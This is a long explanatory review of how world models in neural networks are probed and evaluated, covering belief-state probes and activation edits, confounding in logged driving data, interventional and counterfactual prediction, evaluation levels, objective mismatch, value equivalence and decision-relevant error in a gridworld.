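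For Mess3, however, this picture doesn't show whether the network stores beliefs or only next-letter forecasts. If the belief in state 1 is b₁, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × b₁, and the same formula holds for the other letters. Anyone with the forecasts can therefore calculate the beliefs, so a network that stored only forecasts would produce the same fractal.

### The same forecast now, different ones later

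Telling the two apart requires beliefs that agree about the next observation but disagree about later ones. Shai and colleagues describe a simple process that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle might see "0, 1" or "1, 0".

After "0, 1", the next symbol must be the random bit. After "1, 0", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol therefore has a 50% chance of being 0 after either history. The symbol after that has a 100% chance of being 0 after the first history, but only a 25% chance after the second.

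Suppose the next symbol is 0 in both cases. The following symbol is then certainly 0 after "0, 1, 0", because the random bit has just passed, and certainly 1 after "1, 0, 0". A model that treated "0, 1" and "1, 0" as the same belief would have to give the same forecast for both. Its best forecast would be 50%, which gives a loss of one bit, compared with zero for a perfect predictor.

A recurrent network carries only a summary of the past from step to step, so it must represent the two histories differently to avoid this loss. A transformer can look back at the earlier symbols, so it might instead recover the difference when it is needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much less obvious for transformers and treat it as a hypothesis.

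They tested the hypothesis on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-bit forecast. Regression did not recover the beliefs from the activations of the last layer or any other single layer, but it did from the activations of all the layers together. The last layer only has to produce the next-bit forecast, so it can discard the differences between belief states that share one.

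Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The second figure partly follows from the first, because any regression that recovers the beliefs well will also reproduce their weak relation to the forecasts. The evidence that the network encodes more than its next forecast therefore comes mainly from the R² of 0.95.

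### Accurate readings from directions the network ignores

Shai and colleagues found these beliefs but did not edit them. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) edited them in the same Mess3 network. They made the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's reading to a target belief, then compared the network's new forecast with the one that belief implied.

They also tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and Distributed Alignment Search, which looks for directions in the activations by the effects of changing them. The second method does not try to read the belief accurately.

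| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error in forecasts after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression gave by far the most accurate reading, but edits based on it had almost no effect on the forecasts. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a regression puts on each independent direction of variation in the activations:

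weight = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n is the number of records. Ordinary regression has λ = 0. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, and another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.0001. Their weights are 0.1 and 100. If λ/n is 0.1, they become about 0.098 and 0.001.

The smallest edit that gives the desired reading on the ordinary probe is then a tiny change in the nearly constant direction, which may have little effect on the rest of the network. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weights. Testing on new records did not reveal the problem, because ordinary regression still read the beliefs about ten times more accurately than ridge regression.

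The edits based on ridge regression mostly worked, which supports the claim that the network uses something close to the belief. But the triangle that ridge regression recovered was visibly distorted, so the sharp fractal is a poor picture of the information behind the forecasts. Emneby and colleagues also chose the ridge penalty by testing how well the edits worked, so they would not have found the better probe by judging probes on how accurately they read the belief.

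They repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B, a language model, using the birth years of named people. Edits based on ordinary regression again did not reduce the error, while those based on ridge regression roughly halved it. This time, testing on new records did reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

### Belief states in larger models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* looked for beliefs in six open language models with about two to nine billion parameters. The researchers gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov processes, without training them on such processes. They chose these 40 because the models could predict them well. The forecasts improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

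Linear probes recovered the beliefs from the later positions with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the beliefs were shuffled, R² was very low. A stricter control used sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it. Probes could still recover a surprising amount of the belief that the full process would assign to the last few letters, so a high R² alone is weak evidence that the models track the hidden state. But for most processes, the full sequences gave a higher R² than the control when the belief was based on enough letters, which is better evidence.

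For the edits, the researchers fitted a regression in the other direction, from beliefs to activations. This largely avoids the problem that Emneby and colleagues found, because the edits move the activations only as far as they normally vary with the belief. When the researchers installed a different belief at the last ten positions, the model's forecasts matched it about as well as the unedited model's forecasts matched the original belief. Installing an unrelated belief did not have this effect. Edits in the last third of the layers worked best.

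*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary language, in which a network trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A regression fitted to 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. One control network could guess the current state better than chance, but its activations did not contain the belief. This suggests that the most likely state is easier to read than the probabilities that make up the belief.

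### When behaviour and internals disagree

Tests of behaviour sometimes suggest a worse world model than probes do. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that a bad result on a behavioural test does not by itself establish that a model lacks a robust world model. It says researchers who claim that a model lacks one should either examine the model's internals or explain why their test gets the model to use all its abilities. The orbit network supports this argument, because Internò and colleagues could read much more about force from its activations than the network used after fine-tuning.

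The requirement is reasonable, but how strongly it applies depends on the model. A language model might solve a seating puzzle with a different prompt or more time to reason. A route network has only one kind of output, and it is harder to say what a better test of its directions would elicit.

A network may encode information without using it, as Liao and Cao's pendulum network did with energy. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this and the reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count. Probe accuracy alone therefore can't establish whether activations affect a network's answer.

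In Othello, much of the apparent conflict between probe results and the tests by Vafa and colleagues comes from comparing different networks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites the championship network's failures in those tests as a sign that nearly perfect board readings can coexist with memorisation. But the nearly perfect readings in Li and colleagues' experiment came from the network trained on random legal games, which came close to passing the compression test. The championship network failed that test completely, and the best probe on it misread about six squares per board. The probes and the compression test therefore both rank the network trained on random games higher.

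Findings still conflict on how well Othello networks distinguish boards that allow the same legal moves. After fine-tuning, the transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested often confused such boards, although probes can read the differences between boards in a similar network. The edits by Li and colleagues cannot show whether a network uses those differences, because the researchers scored only the next move. If an edit left the legal moves unchanged, its effect would have to appear later in the game.

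The experiments on language models have the same gap. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* leaves open whether the edited beliefs affect anything beyond the next letter. *RolloutFaith* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations of visual world models for not changing an internal representation once and then following the model's later predictions.

In the building with two corridors, such a test would change the network's encoding of the lamp colour near the entrance and check the door forecast thirty steps later. The tester would also have to stop the network from using the original picture of the lamp. Otherwise the network might undo the edit, as the Othello network did one layer later.

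## Logged data that hide why an action was taken

Editing a network's activations can show what its forecasts depend on, but not whether it predicts the effects of actions correctly. For example, if a guard who knew the corridors steered the robot during the training walks, the model would overestimate how often a left turn leads to a door.

### Drivers who can see the ice

Suppose a model learns from the logs of 2,000 car trips, half of them on icy roads. The drivers can see the ice, and they brake early on 90% of the icy trips and 10% of the dry ones. The logs record whether the driver braked early and whether the car skidded, but not whether the road was icy.

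| Road (not in the log) | Early braking | Trips | Skids | Skid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | Yes | 900 | 180 | 0.20 |
| Icy | No | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Dry | Yes | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry | No | 900 | 45 | 0.05 |

The 1,000 trips with early braking include 180 skids, and the 1,000 without it include 105. A perfect predictor of the logs therefore predicts a skid with probability 0.18 after early braking and 0.105 without it. Early braking looks dangerous because drivers mostly do it on ice.

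Now suppose a control system that cannot detect ice decides when to brake, and half of its roads are icy whatever it does. If it always brakes early, its skid rate is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. If it never does, the rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325. Braking early is therefore safer, although the log forecasts had a lower skid rate for not braking early. A system that relied on those forecasts would never brake early, and it would skid more than twice as often as the drivers, whose overall rate was 0.1425.

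Testing on more held-out trips by the same drivers cannot reveal the mistake, because the forecasts of 0.18 and 0.105 have no excess loss on those trips. A model that forecast the true effects, 0.10 and 0.325, would score about 0.12 bits per trip worse, so a tester who chose the model with the lower loss would choose the wrong one for the control system.

A better learning method would not help either, because a different set of roads could produce the same log. Suppose these roads are all alike, drivers toss a coin to decide whether to brake early, and early braking itself raises the skid rate from 0.105 to 0.18. The log would be the same even though early braking would be the wrong choice on these roads. Statisticians say an effect is not identified when worlds with different effects fit the data equally well.

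### Observing an action and setting it

The do-operator marks the difference between the two kinds of forecast. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to models for planning. Write x for the action, y for the outcome and u for what the log leaves out. The observational and interventional forecasts are

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(u | x) p(y | x, u),

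p(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ p(u) p(y | x, u).

They differ only in how much weight they give to each value of u. Seeing early braking in the logs raises the probability of ice from 0.5 to 0.9, while setting the brakes from outside leaves it unchanged.

A confounder is a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Rezende and colleagues point out that any information the behaviour policy used but the model lacks is a confounder for that model, even if the agent could see it. Many planning models skip intermediate observations to save computation, so they can be confounded even when nothing is hidden from the agent.

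In their example, an agent that visits a forest is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns nothing. Staying at home earns 0.6. The model predicts reward from the actions alone, with no information about which bear the agent met. If the agent hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies in the past, the model learns that a hug in the forest earns 0.85 on average. Committing to a hug in advance earns 0.25 on average. An agent that sees the bear first and hugs only teddies averages 0.5, which is still less than it would earn at home, but a planner that uses the model will leave home because the model predicts 0.85 for a hug.

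A model can make the same error about its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) examines sequence models that act by predicting the next action and then condition on it. When there are hidden confounders, such a model can wrongly treat its own action as evidence about its task. A model of the driving logs that happened to output "brake early" would then give ice a probability of 0.9, though it had received no new information about the road. The paper proposes treating each action as an intervention once the model has produced it. Ordinary conditioning is harmless when there are no hidden confounders.

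### When the log is enough

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for estimating interventional predictions from logs. The recorded history must cover whatever the behaviour policy responded to, and the policy must have taken every relevant action often enough.

Suppose the log also contains a dashboard warning that lights up on icy roads. A tester can then work out the skid rate for each combination of warning and braking, and average over how common the warning is. This calculation, called back-door adjustment, recovers 0.10 and 0.325:

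p(y | do(x)) = Σ_z p(z) p(y | x, z),

where z is the warning. The warning does not have to be accurate. If drivers respond to the light and nothing else, a log of the light is sufficient even if it sometimes misses ice.

The second condition is coverage. If the drivers had braked early on every icy road, the log would have no data on icy trips without early braking. The skid rate for never braking early could then be anything from 0.025 to 0.525. Even in the original example, the estimate of that rate depends heavily on just 100 trips.

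Yu and colleagues say that both conditions hold in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot experiments, where the log contains the information the controller used and the commands it gave. The observational and interventional forecasts are then the same, so low error on logged actions is good evidence that the model predicts the effects of those actions well.

### Actions inferred from video

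The conditions are harder to meet with videos of people, because the videos contain no record of actions. Researchers often infer each action from the frames before and after it with an inverse-dynamics model, or use a tool that converts human movements into robot commands. The person may also have acted on something the camera did not record, such as the weight of a cup.

Inferred actions cause a further problem because the label can depend on the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the driver brakes early on each of 2,000 trips, which removes the confounding. There are 100 skids in the 1,000 trips with early braking and 325 in the 1,000 without it. If an inverse-dynamics model labels every skidding car as not braking early, because the car failed to slow down, its labels would give no skids in 900 trips with early braking and 425 in 1,100 trips without it. The skid rates would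 then be 0 and 0.39 instead of 0.10 and 0.325.

This labelling error is extreme, but it shows why Yu and colleagues conclude that even resetting the environment doesn't generally identify the effect of an inferred action. Test results for such a system apply to the world model together with the tools that label or convert its actions.

### What would have happened on one trip

Suppose a driver did not brake early and skidded on ice. Whether early braking would have prevented that skid is a counterfactual question, because it holds fixed everything else about that trip, including the chance events that contributed to the skid. This is different from asking how often cars skid when someone sets the brakes.

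Icy trips end in a skid 60 times out of 100 without early braking and 20 times out of 100 with it. The 20 trips that skid with early braking may be ones that would skid without it too, in which case early braking would prevent 40 of the 60 skids. Or early braking may prevent all 60 and cause 20 skids on trips that would otherwise have been safe. Both possibilities fit the logs and the results of any experiment that assigns early braking at random.

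*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result, which holds even for a model that knows every interventional distribution exactly. It also shows how an observed outcome can help when the physics is smooth. The proposed estimate is

outcome observed + forecast for the other action − forecast for the action taken.

For example, if the model forecasts that a boat will travel 10 metres east and it travels 12, a hidden current presumably added the other 2. The method adds the same 2 metres to the forecast for any other heading. On four simulated systems, the model explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactuals without this correction and 86–96% with it.

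The estimate assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, so it fails for a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. It would also be unsuitable for abrupt events such as a skid. It needs forecasts that are already right about interventions on average. *WhatIf* (2026), on robotic manipulation, proposes a similar correction and likewise concludes that recorded data alone cannot determine the effect in an individual case.

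Developers of driving models have sometimes claimed counterfactual abilities for models that never use the observed outcome. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two such models on 186 cases in the CARLA driving simulator. In a typical case, another car emerges from a side street after the model's input ends. The researchers reran the same scripted world with the camera car moving differently, once with the other car and once without it. They scored each generated video from 0, for a match with the run without the other car, to 1, for a match with the run that included it, which is the true counterfactual.

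The models' similarity scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.38, depending on the model and the measure. When the researchers also supplied evidence from the original outcome, the averages rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. The low scores show that the models did not answer the counterfactual question, but they are weak evidence that the models were wrong about the effects of actions, because a good interventional forecast may well leave out the other car if the history gives no sign of it.

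### Eight levels of evidence

Yu and colleagues focus on interventions because planning requires them. They argue that researchers often claim a model is useful for decisions but support this with evidence of something else, such as realistic video. They sort evaluation measures into eight levels to make the mismatch visible.

| Level | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look like a real image or video? | Human preference |
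| L1 | Does the forecast match what happened in held-out logs? | Pixel error |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | Rating by a vision-language model |
| L3 | Does it obey basic physics? | Whether hidden objects persist |
| L4 | Does changing the action cause the right change? | Object positions under different actions |
| L5 | Does it predict reward or success? | Calibration of success probabilities |
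| L6 | Does it rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real success rates |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | Gain in real task success |

The perfect predictor of the driving logs has the best possible score at L1, but it fails at L4 and ranks "always brake early" below "never brake early" at L6. The levels do not form a single scale, because a model that produces no images may have no score at L0 and still be useful at L7.

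About 40 of the surveyed works plausibly make claims about decisions. L1 and L7 were the most common levels, and many works reported only those two. About a dozen compared the model's ranking of fixed policies with their true ranking. Almost none reported an exploitability gap, which is the value a model predicts for a plan optimised against it minus the value the plan actually achieves. In the braking example, the optimised plan is never to brake early. The model predicts a skid rate of 0.105 for this plan, but the true rate is 0.325, so with a penalty of 1 per skid the gap is 0.22.

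Combining L1 and L7 leaves the model's contribution unclear, because final success also depends on the planner, the reward estimates and the training data. The counts are approximate, because Yu and colleagues took them from the metrics in their own tables and did not audit every paper.

The classification may also overstate how much interventional evidence exists. A work qualifies for a level if it reports one number aimed at that level's question, and trajectory error is among the measures for L4. If researchers compute trajectory error against logged futures, confounding affects it just as it affects pixel error.

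Yu and colleagues argue that the advice to test models for decisions on decisions is not trivial, because measures of appearance and usefulness disagree in practice. They cite *WorldArena*, where rankings by video quality differed from rankings by usefulness, and *RoboWM-Bench*, where video quality did not reliably predict whether the generated behaviour could be carried out. These benchmarks support separating appearance from usefulness, but they do not show how much of the disagreement comes from confounding.

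### Resetting the world and branching

To measure L4, Yu and colleagues propose returning the environment to the same state and trying different actions from there. The interventional prediction error is

IPE = E[d(Φ(τ̂), Φ(τ))],

where τ̂ is the future the model predicts, τ is the future that follows when the tester carries out the actions, and d is a distance. The function Φ keeps only the features that matter for the task, such as an object's position or whether the gripper touched it. This choice follows the idea of value equivalence, that a model need only be right about what affects the value of a plan.

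In the road example, a tester would return the car to the same point, run it with and without early braking, and repeat this at many points. One point isn't enough because each reset restores a road that is either icy or dry, while the model has only the history and has to average over both. The tester must also choose the points without regard to what the drivers did there. Testing only from points where drivers braked early would give skid rates of 0.18 with early braking and 0.545 without it, because 90% of those roads are icy.

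The proposal also compares the size of the difference between two branches with the size the model predicts. Size alone can mislead, because a model that swapped the two skid rates would predict the correct size, 0.225, but recommend the wrong action. Checking the error on each branch would reveal the swap.

The rest of the protocol tests policies rather than single actions. Testers run fixed policies in closed loop, both in the model and in reality, including some that behave unlike those in the training data. They then optimise a policy inside the model, run it in reality and search for plans that exploit the model's errors. Yu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each level, so that good video quality cannot compensate for a failure at L4.

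Similar proposals differ mainly in what the tester changes. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset of simulated worlds, distinguishes between branches with a new action, branches with a changed physical mechanism, and strict counterfactuals. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) suggests changing hidden states and testing delayed effects as well.

In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) ran a branching test on a small model that predicts how a soft object moves. He copied the complete state of the simulator, applied either the recorded force or one from another episode, and traced the difference through the object's particles, the images and the model's predictions. In 41.5% of 3,000 one-step comparisons, the particles moved differently but the two images were identical, so missing the difference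 in those cases would not be a fault in a model that predicts images.

The model also responded weakly when the difference was visible. In the 579 clearest cases, changing the force changed its prediction by a median of about 7% of the correct distance in one training run and 15% in another. Small changes to its representation of the current state had much larger effects, so the model was not unresponsive in general. Its ordinary test error barely revealed this weakness, since supplying the wrong force at moments when the force changed altered the error against the recorded future by less than 0.04%.

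Confounding is an unlikely cause here, since the simulator appears to have drawn the forces at random. A more likely cause is that the forces' effects were usually much smaller than a pixel, so the model could predict well while almost ignoring them. Subramanian measured only the size of the model's response and did not examine whether it was in the right direction or whether a stronger response would improve planning.

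### Training on the outcomes of other actions

Zhou and Zhang used branches for training as well as testing. From each history, their model simulates 64 action sequences and learns to separate futures with different outcomes, especially when those futures look alike. In one task, Occluded Push, a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden from view, so the image can be the same whether the arm hits or misses. In another, Aliased Maze, the agent moves through corridors with repeated textures.

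They measured separability, the probability that two action sequences with different outcomes are further apart in the model's imagined states than two with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Occluded Push success (%) | Aliased Maze success (%) | Average separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly to reconstruct observations | 47.8 | 52.4 | 0.60 |
| Strongest baseline | 65.1 | 67.3 | 0.71 |
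| Full method | 74.6 | 78.9 | 0.85 |
| Without look-alike pairs | 67.5 | 69.1 | 0.74 |
| With random pairs only | 68.1 | 70.6 | 0.76 |

The results are complete enough to support the main comparison. Each success rate is an average over five training runs on 100 fixed test episodes, and the gains of 9.5 and 11.6 points are large compared with standard errors of about 1.5. The advantage also held when the corridors looked more alike, with 66% success at the highest similarity setting against 55% for the strongest baseline.

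The reason for the gains is less clear. The simulator gave the full method the true outcomes of alternative actions, and Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test a baseline with the same information. They attribute most of the benefit to the look-alike pairs, because removing them caused the largest drop. But the version with only random pairs, and so none of the specially chosen ones, did slightly better than the version without look-alike pairs. The table therefore doesn't establish which pairs matter most.

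Across the five baselines, separability correlated with success at 0.94 in Occluded Push and 0.95 in Aliased Maze. Without the weakest baseline, the published figures give correlations of about 0.78 and 0.84, so the evidence for separability as a general test is modest. Separability, like other distance-based measures, can also be high for a model that distinguishes two futures but assigns them to the wrong actions.

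### What testers can do without resets

A simulator is easy to reset. With a real robot, someone has to put every object back, and a small difference in position may change the result. On a public road, nobody can restore the earlier traffic. As a minimum for real robots, Yu and colleagues suggest a few branches on tabletop tasks, success rates for three to five policies of clearly different strength, and a check on whether the plans the model rates highest succeed. They accept that this is much weaker than their full protocol.

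We can estimate an average effect from trips that start in different conditions. If a coin toss decides whether to brake early on each new trip, ice is equally common in both groups. In the example, 50 trips of each kind would usually be enough to show that early braking is safer, but would involve about 21 skids. Rezende and colleagues object that choosing actions without regard to the situation requires enormous amounts of data in complex environments, because the agent seldom reaches the interesting states.

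They prefer to record the reason for each action. The designer of an artificial agent controls its computations and can log a variable through which its internal state influences its actions. A tester has to guess what human drivers noticed. If the log contains the reason, the tester can also reweight the trips. Drivers skipped early braking on a tenth of icy trips, so each of those trips counts ten times, while each dry trip without early braking counts 1.11 times. The 105 skids then count as 650 in 2,000 trips, which gives the correct rate of 0.325. The weights become very large when an action is rare, so a few unusual trips can dominate the estimate.

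Another substitute is to match logged moments that look alike but led to different actions. Yu and colleagues list this as an approximation to a reset, but the confounding remains if the log omits the reason for the action. For example, two moments on the road may look identical only because the log doesn't record the ice that made the driver slow down in one of them.

When none of these methods is available, we can still use a log to bound an effect, and Zhang and colleagues cite classical work on such bounds. The 1,000 trips without early braking had 105 skids. If nobody had braked early, the other 1,000 trips would have had between 0 and 1,000 skids, so the skid rate for never braking early, across all 2,000 trips, is between 0.0525 and 0.5525. By the same reasoning, the rate for always braking early is between 0.09 and 0.59. Each range contains the true rate for its policy, but the ranges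 overlap so much that we can't tell from the log which policy is safer.

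## Two models with equal error and unequal plans

A model with low error can lead to bad plans even without confounding. A learned model makes some errors even when nothing is hidden and the log is complete, and how much they harm a plan depends on where they occur.

### One objective for the model, another for the controller

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this involves two separate optimisations:

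training: choose the model parameters θ that maximise Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a),

control: choose the actions that maximise the expected value of Σ r(s, a).

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. The reward does not appear in the training objective, so training gives no extra weight to the errors that would ruin a plan. Lambert and colleagues call this objective mismatch, which means optimising one quantity in the hope that another will improve with it.

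Engineers who model machines for control have traditionally avoided much of the problem by collecting data from all the states the machine can reach, so that the model is accurate wherever the controller takes the machine. A learning agent usually has much less data, and most of it comes from the routes it took towards its goal.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they measured likelihood on data from an expert controller, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward. When the test data covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend. A tester can therefore reduce the mismatch between likelihood and reward by testing models near the states that a good controller visits.

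They also showed that the mismatch can persist on data from the controller's own runs. They took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the expert's 179, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward while penalising any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that such models exist close to good ones, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them, because this one was found by an adversarial search.

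As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples near the expert's trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. But performance declined when all the examples were very close to that trajectory, because the model was not robust to small departures from it. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which is usually what the agent is trying to find. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the solutions that other researchers have proposed since. Yu and colleagues argue that the same problem has recurred in recent work on generative world models, which has not adopted these solutions.

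### Models that give a planner the same answers

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge a model by the calculations that a planner will do with it. Many planners work out the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the calculation is

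T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where the policy chooses the action a, the model supplies the probabilities of the next state s′, and γ is the discount. T_π is known as a Bellman operator. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V,

where T_π and T̃_π are the operators of the two models.

Suppose a robot's next move leads to a door, a carpeted room or a tiled room. The door is worth 10 and each room is worth 4. Ignoring discounting and immediate reward, the true probabilities and two models of them give these results.

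| | Door | Carpeted room | Tiled room | Expected value | Excess log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Model that swaps the rooms | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 5.2 | 1.68 |
| Model that is slightly off | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5.5 | 0.01 |

The model that swaps the rooms forecasts poorly but gives the planner the right value, while the model that is slightly off has almost no excess loss but gives the wrong value. If the robot also had to vacuum carpets, a planner might use a function that assigns 5 to the carpeted room and 0 everywhere else. The true value would then be 3.5, but the model that swaps the rooms would give 0.5, so it would no longer be equivalent.

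Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. With every policy and every function, only a perfect model remains, but with just a few, many different models can remain. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities have 180 degrees of freedom. By their bound, equivalence for two suitably different policies and three independent functions may leave as many as 140. Value equivalence therefore supports a claim about planning with the chosen policies and functions, but it may be weak evidence about the model's knowledge of the rest of the world.

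Maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network can represent one, because it spreads limited capacity over all transitions. Grimm and colleagues tested this on two small games and cart-pole by restricting the models' capacity. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than those trained for likelihood, especially when capacity was very small.

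### Equal totals in a gridworld

Comparing models that have the same total error in different places would directly test whether the location of errors matters. Wang, Fan and Huang built models for this comparison in *Not All Errors Matter*. Their world is an 8-by-8 grid with a wall and one door. An agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal. Perfect play takes 11 to 13 steps.

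Twelve numbers describe the gridworld's state. Six matter to the task: the agent's two coordinates, the key's two coordinates, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The others are a colour that stays fixed for the episode, a bit that switches at every step, and the coordinates of two distractor objects. The agent sees all twelve, so the experiment does not test whether a model tracks hidden state.

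Decision-relevant prediction error counts only the features on which the decision depends:

DRPE = E[(1/H) Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²],

where sₜⱼ is the true value of feature j after t steps, ŝₜⱼ is the model's prediction, and H is 10 steps. The weights wⱼ add up to one and are zero for irrelevant features. Equal weights on all twelve features give the total error instead. For example, a model with a squared error of 0.3 on each irrelevant feature and none on the others has a total error of 0.15 and a DRPE of 0. If its errors fall on the relevant features instead, the total is still 0.15 but the DRPE is 0.3.

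Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding different amounts of random noise to the true rules of the world. To choose each move, a planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves in the model and scored where each one ended. It made the first move of the best sequence, observed the true state and planned again.

| Noise on relevant features | Noise on irrelevant features | Total error | DRPE | Success (%) |
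|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.020 | 0 | 97 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37 |
| None | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97 |

The two models in the middle rows have almost the same total error, but their success rates are 60 points apart. The model in the last row has twelve times the total error of the one that fails, but it plans as well as a perfect model.

Wang and colleagues then added seven models trained on data. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for DRPE. A rank correlation of −1 means that ordering the models from least to most error also orders them from most to least successful. For the 48 noise models alone, the correlations were −0.32 and −0.98.

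These correlations are less informative than the matched pair. The planner reads only the six relevant features, so noise on the others cannot affect its choices. Both success and DRPE therefore depend only on how much noise the researchers added to the relevant features, and a correlation near −1 shows little more than that adding noise to those features lowers success. The weak correlation for total error depends on which models the researchers included. Among the eight models without added noise on irrelevant features, total error predicts the ranking by success as well as DRPE does. Wang and colleagues accept that decisions depend on decision-relevant features by definition, and that their argument depends on the noise models.

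Noise of 0.1 grid cells on the relevant features did not reduce the planner's success rate, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest cell. Success fell to 85% with noise of 0.2 cells and 46% with 0.3. Noise on these features also did more damage when the planner looked further ahead, because each imagined step added more noise.

### The same models on another task

An error that is harmless in one task can be harmful in another. Wang and colleagues added a task in which the fixed colour determines which of two squares is the goal and which is a hazard that ends the episode. They compared a model with noise on the colour to a model with equally strong noise on the switching bit.

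| Noise on | Total error | Success, original task (%) | Success, colour task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | 0.310 | 97 | 82 |
| Switching bit | 0.333 | 97 | 97 |

On the colour task, the model with the lower total error does worse. It led the agent into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, and the agent ran out of time in another 8. DRPE with weights for the new task detects the problem, since it is 0.214 for this model and 0 for the other. The models were tied on the original task, so the change of task broke a tie, although the paper describes the result as a reversal of their ranking. The result does reverse the ranking by total error.

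### Seven learned models that neither error ranks

The results are very different for the seven learned models, which are small neural networks trained on between 4,000 and 20,000 recorded steps, some from a skilled player and some from random moves. Five used the same amount of data but weighted errors differently in training.

| Training | Steps | Total error | DRPE | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
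| Relevant features only | 20,000 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4 |
| More weight on relevant features | 20,000 | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35 |
| More weight on key and door events | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79 |
| Equal weights | 20,000 | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75 |
| Less weight on relevant features | 20,000 | 0.168 | 0.105 | 40 |
| Equal weights | 4,000 | 0.187 | 0.125 | 47 |
| Equal weights | 12,000 | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70 |

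Total error and DRPE rank these models in the same order. Both measures have a rank correlation of +0.43 with success, so the models with more error tended to plan better. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and without the top two rows the correlation would be −0.6. But DRPE clearly failed in the top row, where the model with the lowest DRPE reached the goal in only 4% of episodes.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that this model drifts. It never learned to predict the irrelevant features, but it feeds its predictions of them back in, so its inputs soon look unlike anything in its training data. Drift may be part of the explanation, but the error measure also runs the model on its own predictions, and does so for ten steps, while the planner for the learned models looked only two steps ahead. To explain the difference in plans, the drift would have to be worse for the moves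 the planner tried than for the recorded moves. We can't tell whether it was, because the published errors cover only the recorded moves.

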